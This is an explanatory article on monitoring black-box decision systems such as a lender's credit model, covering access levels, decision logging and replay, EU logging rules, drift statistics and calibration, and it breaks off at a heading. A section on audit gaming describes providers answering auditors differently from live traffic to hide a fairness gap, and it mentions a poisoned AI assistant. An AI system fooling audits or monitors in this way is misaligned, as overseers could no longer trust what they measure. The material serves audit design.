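# Monitoring Black-Box Decision Systems with Explanations, Counterfactual Probes and Challenger Models

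## What a black-box decision system is and what monitoring has to catch

A decision system is a statistical or machine-learning model together with everything else used to turn data about a person into a decision, including the code that prepares the data, the threshold that separates yes from no, and the people who can overrule the result. Banks use them to grant loans, employers to sort job applications, public agencies to award benefits, and hospitals to rank patients by urgency. In a *black-box* decision system, the people responsible cannot read the model, so they have to judge the system mostly by its inputs and outputs.

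Monitoring means checking that the system still does what it should for as long as it runs. A one-off audit cannot do this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because the model, the software around it and its users' behaviour all change.

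The model is only one part of the system, and many errors start elsewhere, so a decision can be wrong even if the model is perfect. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, needs more than 130 facts about each person. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that if staff make one mistake per hundred entries when typing these in, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake.

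### Secret models and unreadable models

Rudin distinguishes two meanings of "black box". A model can be too complicated for any human to follow, or it can be proprietary, with an owner who refuses to disclose it. COMPAS is secret, but its documentation suggests that it is not especially complicated, as the philosophy paper *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes. A large neural network published in full is the opposite case, because anyone can download it but it is still too complicated to follow. A contract or a court order can force an owner to disclose a secret model, but disclosure does not make a complicated model easier to understand.

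Secrecy is common because firms buy many of their models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that a third of AI applications in use came from outside suppliers. Of the firms using AI or planning to, 46% said they only partly understood their own AI, while 34% said they understood it completely. The survey attributes the partial understanding largely to bought-in models. A newer survey by the same two bodies found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) tells US banks to monitor vendor models even where the vendor withholds code, data or methodology.

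### Three levels of access

How much an observer can find out depends on what they can get hold of. The usual scale has three steps:

- With *black-box access*, the observer sees only inputs and outputs.
- With *grey-box access*, the observer also sees some of the workings, such as logs or the raw scores behind each decision.
- With *white-box access*, the observer sees the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output).

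Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, base these levels on what an investigator can obtain rather than the investigator's job, since the same party may have more access in one case than in another. Typically, the company that built the model has white-box access, and a firm that deploys somebody else's model has grey-box access, which they call the most common position in practice. A regulator who arrives after something has gone wrong often starts with only inputs and outputs.

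Papers differ on where grey-box and white-box access begin. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count a limited view of a network's activations as grey-box. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes that some people use "white-box" when the auditor gets raw scores and no weights. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, use a finer scale that runs from the final output to the raw score and then inward through a neural network one layer at a time. So the phrase "white-box audit" means little unless the reader knows what the auditor saw. Casper and colleagues also add "outside-the-box" access, which does not fit on this scale and which an auditor with all of the weights could still lack. It covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's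 own test results.

### A lender and its credit model

A hypothetical lender buys a credit model from a vendor and uses it to score 10,000 loan applications a month. The model estimates each applicant's probability of default, the chance that they will fail to repay, from facts such as income, existing debt, time in their current job and credit bureau score. The lender approves applicants below 10% and refuses the rest, though a loan officer can overturn decisions close to that threshold. In a typical month, it approves about 6,000 people and refuses about 4,000.

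The model is *gradient-boosted*, which was the most common type in the Bank of England survey, at 32% of applications. It consists of many small decision trees. Each tree puts an applicant through a few yes-or-no questions (is the debt above half of yearly income? has the job lasted less than a year?) and ends in a number, positive for more risk and negative for less. In training, the software builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left over. To score an applicant, the model adds up the numbers from all the trees. This sum, *s*, is the raw score, and a fixed formula turns it into a probability:

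p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of −2.2 gives a probability of 10%, exactly where the lender draws its line, and a sum of 0 would give 50%.

Anyone can read one of these trees, but five hundred are too many to follow together, because debt may come up in two hundred of them, each time in combination with something else. The lender's model is opaque in both of Rudin's senses, because the vendor keeps the trees secret and the lender could not follow them even if it had them. The lender has grey-box access because it receives the raw scores and keeps its own logs. The vendor has white-box access to the questions and the numbers at the ends of the trees, which serve as weights, although a tree model has no activations in the neural-network sense. A refused applicant knows only one input and one output.

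The lender's job is hard because it learns whether a loan has defaulted only after twelve months. Machine-learning practitioners call the true outcome of a case its *label*, and outcomes that arrive late are *delayed labels*. By the time the lender knows how January's borrowers turned out, it has scored another 120,000 applications with the same model. Worse, the 4,000 people it refuses each month never get the chance to repay or default, so it never gets labels for them. By refusing them, the lender loses part of the evidence on whether its decisions were right, a problem called *selective labels*.

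An advertising system records almost at once whether someone clicked, so teams can check its predictions quickly. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) describes it as more common for labels, the true outcomes needed to measure accuracy, to be scarce. It says that teams then monitor the inputs and predictions as a proxy for accuracy. How well this works depends on what has gone wrong.

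### What can go wrong

The simplest fault is a broken data feed. Equifax (2022), a major US credit bureau, disclosed that a coding error on an old server had disrupted the calculation of some credit scores between March 17 and April 6 of that year. Most scores did not change, but fewer than 300,000 people seeking credit had theirs shift by 25 points or more. The trade outlet National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) reported that about 12% of scores may have had miscalculated inputs. The underlying credit reports stayed correct, so a person who checked their own report would have found no error. Over those three weeks, the example lender's model would have processed about 7,000 applications as designed, but with some of the numbers wrong.

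Applicants can also change while every part of the system works correctly. Suppose the lender starts advertising to students, and the share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 30%. A young borrower with a given income and debt is no more likely to default than before. Klaise and colleagues call this covariate shift, where the mix of inputs, p(x), changes but the probability of each outcome given the inputs, p(y|x), does not. This is a risk because the vendor trained the model on few people like these, so its estimates for them are based on little data.

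A change in the link between inputs and default is harder to detect. Suppose interest rates rise, and people whose finances used to imply an 8% risk of default now default 12% of the time. Their applications look the same as last year's, so the model still returns 8%, and the lender keeps approving people who belong above its 10% line. An alarm on inputs or scores won't go off, and the defaults that would reveal the problem are a year away. This kind of change is called *concept shift*. *Drift* is the general term for both changes in the applicants and changes in what their details imply.

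Monitoring also has to catch unequal treatment of a group. Suppose the 10,000 applicants divide evenly into two groups, and the lender approves 3,200 people from one and 2,800 from the other. The approval rates are 64% and 56%. The 8-percentage-point difference is the *demographic parity gap*, which *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) defines as the difference between two groups' chances of a favourable prediction. Such a gap is a reason to investigate, but it proves little alone because the groups may differ in income or debt. It would be more informative to compare how often the lender refused people in each group who would have repaid, but the lender has no repayment outcomes for refused applicants.

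A score can also be right for a bad reason. For example, the model might predict a 15% chance of default for nearly everyone who applies through one broker, and about 15% of them might in fact default, so the model would pass every accuracy check. But it bases the score on the broker's code, because in the training data this broker's customers had unstable work. If the broker starts bringing in salaried customers, their scores will stay at 15%, and the lender will turn away good borrowers without finding out that they would have repaid. In other cases the reason is objectionable even though the scores are accurate, as when the model uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity.

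Finally, the outputs the lender examines may not be the model's own. This can happen by accident, for example when the lender sends 200 test applications to the vendor's test server, which still runs last year's version. It can also be deliberate. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists, among the known ways to game an audit, a platform that answers the auditor's queries differently from its regular traffic. Goyal and colleagues study a developer who answers a query with the model's response to some other input. A vendor could hide the 8-point gap this way by giving each test applicant in the disfavoured group the score of a similar applicant in the favoured one. The measured gap would fall to about zero, while the live system would stay the same.

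### Explanations, stand-ins and rivals

One tool for catching these faults is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, such as a list of the inputs that raised an applicant's score. Some of these methods only need to query the model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes one that reports which changes to a case would have altered the decision.

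A *surrogate* is a simpler model trained to imitate another model's outputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) requires a surrogate to mimic the black box and be understandable to humans. The lender could fit a single small decision tree to the vendor's scores and use the tree to interpret them. But the tree's explanation may not apply to the vendor's model. This uncertainty arises with every surrogate and is the basis of Rudin's objection to using them.

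A *challenger* is a separately built model for the same task as the vendor's model, trained on real repayments and defaults. Where the two disagree, either may be wrong. A surrogate is also an extra model beside the main one, but it is trained on the vendor's scores and should reproduce them, including their mistakes.

Researchers mostly measure how well any of these models ranks people by using *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two borrowers who defaulted had scores of 20% and 9%, and three who repaid had scores of 5%, 8% and 12%, the defaulter would have the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. The AUROC would be 5/6, or about 0.83. The same measure works for a fault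 detector, with faulty cases as the positives. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss errors that matter to a lender. If a broken feed doubled every score, the AUROC would not change, but thousands of applicants would land on the wrong side of the 10% line.

### The dispute over looking inside

Researchers disagree about how much can be learned about a model without examining its internals. One side holds that behaviour is what matters, because a model's decisions, not its weights, help or harm people, and that outsiders can test behaviour. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because queries show how the actual system behaves, work on any type of model, and can be repeated at will, which is hard to do with a human hiring manager. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a stronger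 view, that one can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding its inner workings. The other side replies that testers cannot try every possible application and have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that rare failures slip through, that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the answers without fixing the flaw. On this view, someone has to examine the model's inner workings. Companies resist such access on grounds of trade secrecy and privacy, and Goyal and colleagues called the dispute unresolved in November 2026. Much of the disagreement is about which faults affect outputs that a tester would think to request. A broken data feed usually does, but bad reasoning may not until the world changes. Queries also show the system's real behaviour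 only if the answers come from the model that is making the decisions.

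## Recording each decision so that it can be replayed

To check whether the vendor's live model is the one it bought, a lender can start with its own records. If it has logged enough about an old application, it can rerun that application through the same version of the system and check that the score is the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines *replay* as rerunning a decision on its recorded inputs. This is different from asking a model afterwards to give a reason for what it did.

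### What to record

The lender's record of one refused application might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 11:05:42 | Matching the decision to software releases and outages |
| Input as received | Income 3,000 a month, debt 15,000 | Starting point for the replay |
| Input as transformed | Income 36,000 a year, debt ratio 0.42 | Telling data errors from model errors |
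| Data pipeline version | 4.1 | Repeating the data preparation |
| Model version | 7.2 | Repeating the scoring |
| Raw score | −1.90, or 13.0% | Comparing results exactly |
| Threshold | 10% | Checking the yes or no |
| Human override | None | Telling a person's choice from a fault |
| Final action | Refused | What happened to the applicant |
| Explanation given | High debt for income | Checking the stated reason later |
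| Random seed | None | Repeating any random step |

The lender needs the input in both raw and transformed form because models don't reliably reject bad data. Ordinary software often stops when a value makes no sense, but *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) points out that a model may keep making predictions from corrupted inputs, for example after someone changes a measurement from feet to yards. If the log held only a transformed yearly income of 3,000, nobody could tell whether the applicant was very poor or the pipeline had failed to multiply a monthly figure by twelve.

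The raw score matters because "refused" covers both an applicant who scored 10.1% and one who scored 60%. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), an audit of a filter that blocks malicious instructions to AI systems, found that nobody could check the filter's blocking threshold, because the log left out the score that the threshold applied to. Order and time also belong in the record. In the same audit, one rule blocked some of the first 48 requests and none after that, so identical inputs got different outcomes depending on when they arrived.

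The lender should write down its explanation when it makes the decision. Brandes (2026) recounts in *Record Sufficiency* that US courts judge a government agency on the grounds it gave at the time and distrust reasons it supplies later. The lender's trees make no random choices when they score, but some explanation software does. Replaying that software's output requires the random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, because the same seed gives the same sequence of "random" choices.

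Collecting all of this in one place takes work because the vendor's server records which model version ran, the lender's rules software holds the threshold, and the loan officer's notes sit in a third system. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reviews more than 25 existing log formats and finds none that covers the model, the rules, the links between systems and the human oversight together. Its proposed format puts all four in a single record for each decision. A lender could also give every application a number that all three systems store.

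### The replay test

The lender can test last month's 10,000 decisions in four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 of them at random.
2. Run each input as received through the logged version of the data pipeline, and compare the result with the logged transformed input.
3. Run the logged transformed input through the logged model version, and compare the raw scores.
4. Apply the logged threshold to the logged score, allow for any override, and compare the result with the final action.

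Each step starts from logged values rather than the previous step's result, so an error in data preparation can't spread and look like an error in the model. The vendor has to run step 3 because it holds the trees, and it can do so only if it has kept old versions of the model. The score comparison should allow for tiny differences, say 0.0001, because computers round decimals and may add up the outputs of the five hundred trees in a different order.

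Suppose 988 decisions reproduce and 12 do not.

Seven of the 12 fail in data preparation. According to the time field, all seven ran between 14:00 and 16:00 on 9 March, and in each the logged yearly income equals the monthly income as received. When the lender reruns the archived pipeline version 4.1, it multiplies by twelve correctly, so different code ran that afternoon. An engineer had put a quick fix live without changing the version number. The lender would have caught this sooner if it had logged a *hash* of the code, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if they do. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to running and testing language models, also recommends recording exact revisions, not only names. Because the sample is a tenth of the month, about 70 applications probably have the same error. The lender can find them all by searching the full log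 for those two hours, then score them again with the right incomes.

Four more pass the data check but get a different score from the model. One has a logged score of −2.31, a 9.0% risk, and the lender approved it. The archived version 7.2 returns −2.05, or 11.4%, which would have meant a refusal. All four date from the last two days of the month, shortly before the vendor announced version 7.3, and when the vendor runs them through 7.3, it reproduces the logged scores exactly. The vendor had moved some traffic to the new model early. The lender missed this because it logged the version number from its own settings instead of from the vendor's reply. If the lender had logged no version at all, it would have had the same problem as the auditor in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, who gets a different answer on replay and can't tell whether the cause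 is chance, a new model version or a changed input.

Replaying the last case gives the recorded 8%, which should have led to approval, but the lender refused the loan and the override field is empty. A loan officer probably overrode the decision without recording it. The log doesn't contain enough information to confirm this, so someone has to ask the lender's staff.

A sample can miss a rare fault. If ten of the month's 10,000 decisions are wrong, each has a 90% chance of being left out of a sample of 1,000, so the sample has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of missing all ten. Tree models score so quickly that the lender might as well replay the whole month. Language models are harder to replay. *Inference for Reasoning Models* warns that even a good record does not guarantee an identical result, because the result may also depend on what other requests the server was handling and what it had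 stored from earlier ones.

Replay finds differences between the system as documented and the system that ran, but not errors that both share. During the Equifax fault, wrong credit scores would have gone into the lender's log as inputs, and every decision would have replayed without a mismatch. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly notes that many existing logs hold enough to repeat a decision but too little to judge whether the model suited the task or had the right data. Once Equifax disclosed the fault, though, the lender could have used the log to find the applications from the affected weeks and score them again with corrected figures.

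### Whether the record is true

All of this assumes an accurate and complete log, which automatic checks do little to establish. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records, each with one defect, and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It even passed a record in which the rule, the limits and the way to appeal were blank. A false record also passes if it is properly filled in. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their timing or content.

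One defence is to store in each record a hash of the record before it, so that anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain. Solozobov notes that an early design of this type exposes changes to entries written before a break-in, but can't stop an intruder from deleting records or adding false ones afterwards. A chain also can't reveal a decision that nobody logged. To detect missing decisions, the lender needs a second record that somebody else keeps. It could compare its log with the vendor's count of scoring requests, or with the loans it paid out.

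### What an investigator can reach

After a failure, what most investigators can establish depends on the log. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an imaginary financial firm whose AI assistant, bought from another company, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's builder has white-box access and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has grey-box access and can use its logs and settings to show that a suspicious document in the assistant's files does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a finding of medium confidence. The regulator has only black-box access and can show that the harm was systematic, but not whether it came from the model or the inputs. It then learns that the builder has already updated the model.

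A regulator investigating the example lender without the logs would face the same problem. It could send new applications to today's model, but would learn little about the model that ran in March. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) are more hopeful about regulators. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, they list regulators as typically having grey-box or white-box access, with system documentation or logs to review. The difference may be timing, since a regulator that starts with nothing can often demand the logs later, provided somebody kept them.

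Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how fast it disappears. Values in a processor's memory go first, followed by the model's full input, which is usually lost when the request ends unless the system stores it. Model weights and training data last longest, but they normally stay with the developer. So the firm that first notices the harm tends to have the least access to the evidence that would best explain it. They write that the main difficulty with logs is often whether they exist at all. If the lender had stored only "refused", it could not rebuild the application six months later from the applicant's current credit file, because the figures in the file would have changed.

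They also call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model and settings that produced it. If the vendor's replies had included signed version numbers, the lender would have known that day that version 7.3 had scored those four applications. Attestation is still a proposal, and nobody has yet tested their wider procedure on real investigations.

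### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, which according to the National Law Review include the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as credit assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, let the provider follow the system after sale, and let the deployer (the organisation using it) monitor its operation.

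Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those systems must log the period of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It does not mention a credit model's raw score or threshold. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), gives a fuller list in a non-binding guide, including the model's version and settings, the inputs and their source, and the outputs.

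Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Six months would be too short for the example lender, which waits twelve months to learn who has defaulted and would by then have no inputs left to compare with the outcomes. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must instead keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires of them.

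These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. It did not change the wording of the three articles. Systems already in use before those dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private EU lender that installs a credit model in 2026 and does not change its design could therefore remain exempt from the logging duty for years.

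Compliance also doesn't guarantee a useful log. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can comply with the letter of Article 12 and still fail to support the human oversight that Article 14 requires, if a reader can't connect its entries to the question at hand. One example would be a file of 10,000 timestamps and scores with no application numbers.

### Full inputs and data protection

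A log suitable for replay is also a large store of personal data. After a year the lender would hold the incomes, debts and job histories of 120,000 applicants, including 48,000 it rejected. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) therefore treats rules for deleting records as part of record-keeping, alongside version control.

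The simplest compromise is to remove data the model does not use. The lender can strip names and addresses from the replay log without affecting any scores, but if it removes income, it can no longer replay the decisions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests setting rules field by field, encrypting or restricting access to some fields and permanently redacting others.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI that coordinates medical care, stores pointers to the patient's record and a hash of the system's input, which avoids keeping a second copy of the data. If the hospital later updates the record, the hash can show that something changed but can't recover the old value, so the method needs a source that keeps its own history.

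Solozobov proposes keeping a light record of every decision, more context for a sample, and everything for those with the highest stakes. The lender might keep full inputs only for refusals and for scores near 10%. This would save storage and expose fewer people's data, but the lender could no longer replay a clear approval if the borrower later defaulted.

Deletion also conflicts with tamper-proofing, because removing one person's entry breaks a chain of hashes. For logs on a blockchain, Solozobov describes the solution as a mixed design that holds some of the data outside the chain. The lender could likewise keep personal details in a separate store and only their hashes in the chain, then delete the details when they are due for deletion. AESIA adds that someone must authorise and document each deletion, and that records involved in a legal case must stay until someone authorises their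 removal.

Sometimes the lender needs data that the model doesn't use. It can't measure the 8-point gap between two groups unless it knows who belongs to which, and if the groups are ethnic, the GDPR gives that information special protection. Providers of high-risk systems were already allowed to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the July 2026 regulation extends that permission to deployers.

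### Decisions that nobody asked for

Even a complete and accurate log covers only the applications people made, with the details they contained at the time. It can show that everyone who came through a certain broker scored about 15%, but not what the same people would have scored without the broker's code. Comparing them with similar applicants from other brokers gives a hint, though those applicants will differ in other ways too. Replay can't show what the scores would have been either, since it runs the model on the same inputs again.

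## Detecting changes in inputs and scores before outcomes are known

The lender can use its log before any borrower has had time to default. Each month it can compare the new applications with an older set, the *reference*, and look for changes in the inputs and scores. The best reference is the vendor's training data, since the vendor fitted the model to it. If the vendor keeps that data secret, the lender can use its own first few months of applications.

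### The population stability index

Banks usually measure such changes with the *population stability index* (PSI). An analyst sorts the values of one input into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin. If p_i is the reference's share in bin i and q_i is the share among the new cases, then

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all bins. When a bin's share grows, both factors are positive, and when it shrinks, both are negative. Every change therefore adds to the total, and none cancels another.

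Suppose the lender's advertising to students raises the share of applicants under 25 from 10% to 30%, as in the earlier example:

| Age | Reference | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 10% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 25–39 | 40% | 31% | 0.02 |
| 40–59 | 35% | 27% | 0.02 |
| 60 and over | 15% | 12% | 0.01 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.27 |

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces PSI and its customary cut-offs to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. A PSI below 0.10 calls for no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Some monitoring teams instead set a single alarm at 0.2. The lender's PSI of 0.27 would count as serious by either standard, even though young borrowers with a given income and debt are no riskier than before in this example. PSI measures how much the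 applicants have changed, but it doesn't measure how well the model performs after the change.

The lender can also compute PSI on the scores. This gives one number for the whole model, and a fault that doubled every score would show up clearly. But changes in two inputs can offset each other in the score, for example if applicants' incomes and debts both rise, so it makes sense to monitor the inputs as well as the scores.

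### Two other drift tests

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (KS test) compares two groups without sorting values into bins. For every value of an input, the analyst works out what share of each group lies at or below it, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. In the age example, 30% of the new applicants are under 25, against 10% of the reference, so the gap there is 0.20. The test then gives the probability of a gap at least as big as the largest gap observed if both groups came from the same population, and analysts commonly raise an alarm when this is below 5%. The gap needed to trigger the alarm shrinks as the batch grows. With a continuous input and a large reference, it is about 0.19 for a batch of 50 and about 0.014 for a batch of 10,000.

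PSI and the KS test normally compare the distribution of one input at a time. Klaise and colleagues point out that such measures miss changes in the relationships between inputs. For example, incomes and debts could each keep the same distribution while the largest debts moved from the richest applicants to the poorest.

A classifier can detect this change. The analyst mixes old and new applications, labels each one "old" or "new", trains the classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, its AUROC will be close to 0.5, the same as guessing. A higher value indicates a difference between the old and new applications. The classifier must be able to combine inputs, as decision trees do. A simple linear model would probably miss the change in who holds the debt.

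### Why small batches raise false alarms

Suppose a small broker sends the lender 50 applicants a month. The lender sorts their scores into ten bins that each held 10% of the reference, so it expects five people per bin. By chance, five bins might get seven people each and the other five three each. Each bin with seven adds 0.013 to the PSI and each bin with three adds 0.020. The total is 0.17, close to the alarm level of 0.2, even though the broker's customers are the same kind of people as before.

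When nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of new cases and B is the number of bins. The mean of this distribution is B − 1, so with ten bins, sampling noise alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.018 for 500.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples at each of several sizes. With ten bins and no change in the population, the population stability index (PSI) reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50. When they introduced a moderate change, with a true PSI of 0.1, the estimated PSI reached 0.25 in 54.6% of samples of 50 but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. The larger samples gave more accurate estimates, because the true PSI was well below 0.25 and many of the alarms in small samples came from noise.

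In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms over 30 simulated days using Adult Income, a standard set of US census records with 14 inputs and about 30,000 people. Singh drew each day's batch at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh set the PSI alarm level at 0.2, used ten bins, and averaged the counts below over five runs.

| Cases per day | Average PSI expected from noise | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
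|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 1.6 |

With 300 or more cases, the PSI check produced no alarms. The lender receives about 330 applications a day, so it could run a daily check on all of them together, but not on each small broker's applications.

Watching many inputs makes the problem worse. With 50 cases, a single input has roughly a one in three chance of exceeding 0.2 through noise alone. If 14 inputs varied independently, at least one would exceed it almost every day. This doesn't fully explain Singh's results, because the same calculation for 150 cases gives less than one alarm day per month, and Singh counted 12. Rare values may be responsible, since they leave some bins nearly empty and the logarithm gives those bins a lot of weight.

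The KS test has the same weakness when a lender runs it on many inputs. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 14 independent tests run daily have a 51% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^14), or about 15 alarm days a month. The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Testing each input at the resulting 0.36% level keeps the daily chance of any false alarm below 5%, but makes a real change in one input harder to detect. In Singh's experiment, the KS test raised an alarm on at most 0.4 days in 30. Even a single test at the 5% level should produce 1.5, so the rate may not be as low for other users.

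With large batches, fixed cut-offs can instead miss serious faults. Suppose a fault in the credit bureau's data moves 140 of 7,000 applicants from the highest of ten score bins to the lowest. Those bins now hold 8% and 12% of applicants instead of 10% each. The PSI is 0.008, far too low to trigger an alarm, although 140 people have badly wrong scores. Noise alone would produce a PSI of only about 0.0013 on average, so a test that accounts for sample size would easily detect the change.

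Such a test would also flag many harmless changes, because with enough cases almost any difference is statistically significant. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose choosing a tolerable shift in advance and raising an alarm only when there is evidence of a larger one. However, their recommended tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. With their example settings and 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal groups of 500, the red zone, which calls for rebuilding the model, starts at a shift equivalent to about 31 people per group. Many lenders would consider that shift too small to justify a rebuild.

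### Fewer false alarms mean slower detection

Any alarm level is a compromise between detecting changes quickly and avoiding false alarms. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, measured this with a simulated fraud model that approves or declines card payments in batches of 1,000. Partway through the simulation, a retrained version starts declining more customers from one group, although that group is no more likely to commit fraud. A monitor tracks a statistic based on the model's errors and raises an alarm when the statistic moves a set number of standard deviations from its normal level. Each row summarizes 30 runs, and the delay covers only the runs in which the monitor detected the change.

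| Alarm level (standard deviations) | Runs in which the monitor detected the change | Mean delay (batches) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 17.9 | 0.43% |
| 4 | 100% | 35.1 | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 82.7 | 0% |

Raising the alarm threshold from three to four standard deviations removed the few remaining false alarms, but about 17,000 more payments went through before the monitor detected the fault. The monitor detected a weaker version of the same fault in 83% of runs at three standard deviations and 43% at four.

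The simulation also shows how a summary of all decisions can hide a serious change. After the retraining, the operators adjusted the model to keep the overall decline rate at 12.5%, so an alarm on that rate never went off. But the share of legitimate customers wrongly declined rose from 11% to 25% in the affected group and fell to 5% in the other. The example lender could reduce this risk by checking scores separately for each group, though the smaller groups would make the results noisier. It could not use Aldridge and Krawciw's monitor in time, because that monitor needs true outcomes, which arrive within weeks in fraud detection but take a year for the lender.

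Detection speed also depends on the method. Singh gradually raised the ages in batches of 200 over ten days. When the final increase was 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift, PSI on 84%, and the old-versus-new classifier, set to raise an alarm at an AUROC of 0.6, on 46%. When the final increase was five years, the KS test raised an alarm on 30% of those days, PSI on 40%, and the classifier on none. This comparison favours the single-input tests because only one input changed.

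### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

A correct drift alarm does not show whether the model has become less accurate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the link between drift measures and loss of performance as weak. It gives the example of a fault that wipes out a whole group of inputs with little effect, while a short delay in updating another input seriously harms performance.

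A more direct approach uses the probabilities that the model already produces. They are *calibrated* if they match what happens, so that among all applicants with a score of 8%, 8% would default. If the scores are calibrated, the lender can estimate the number of defaults by adding them up. Suppose the average score is 4% among the 6,000 people it approves and 25% among the 4,000 it refuses:

| | Would default | Would repay |
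|---|---|---|
| Approved | 240 | 5,760 |
| Refused | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The lender can estimate most common measures of performance from these four numbers. For example, it refuses 1,000 of the 1,240 people who would default, or 81%. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses the same calculations to evaluate a classifier of astronomical objects whose true classes are unknown.

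If Y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, and S is the score, calibration means that P(Y = 1 | S) = S. Averaging both sides over all applicants gives P(Y = 1) = E[S], so the default rate equals the average score. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which deals with classifiers used for safety checks, proves the equivalent result separately for each predicted class, provided that the scores are calibrated within that class. The lender's scores would therefore have to be calibrated both among approvals and among refusals.

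Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy under this assumption, and derive its margin of error. For the lender's 240 expected defaults, chance variation has a standard deviation of about 15, so a result between 210 and 270 would be unremarkable. A larger sample shrinks this margin relative to the total but does not correct systematic errors in the scores. In their experiments on artificial data, the error of the estimate often rose linearly with the calibration error.

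### When calibration breaks

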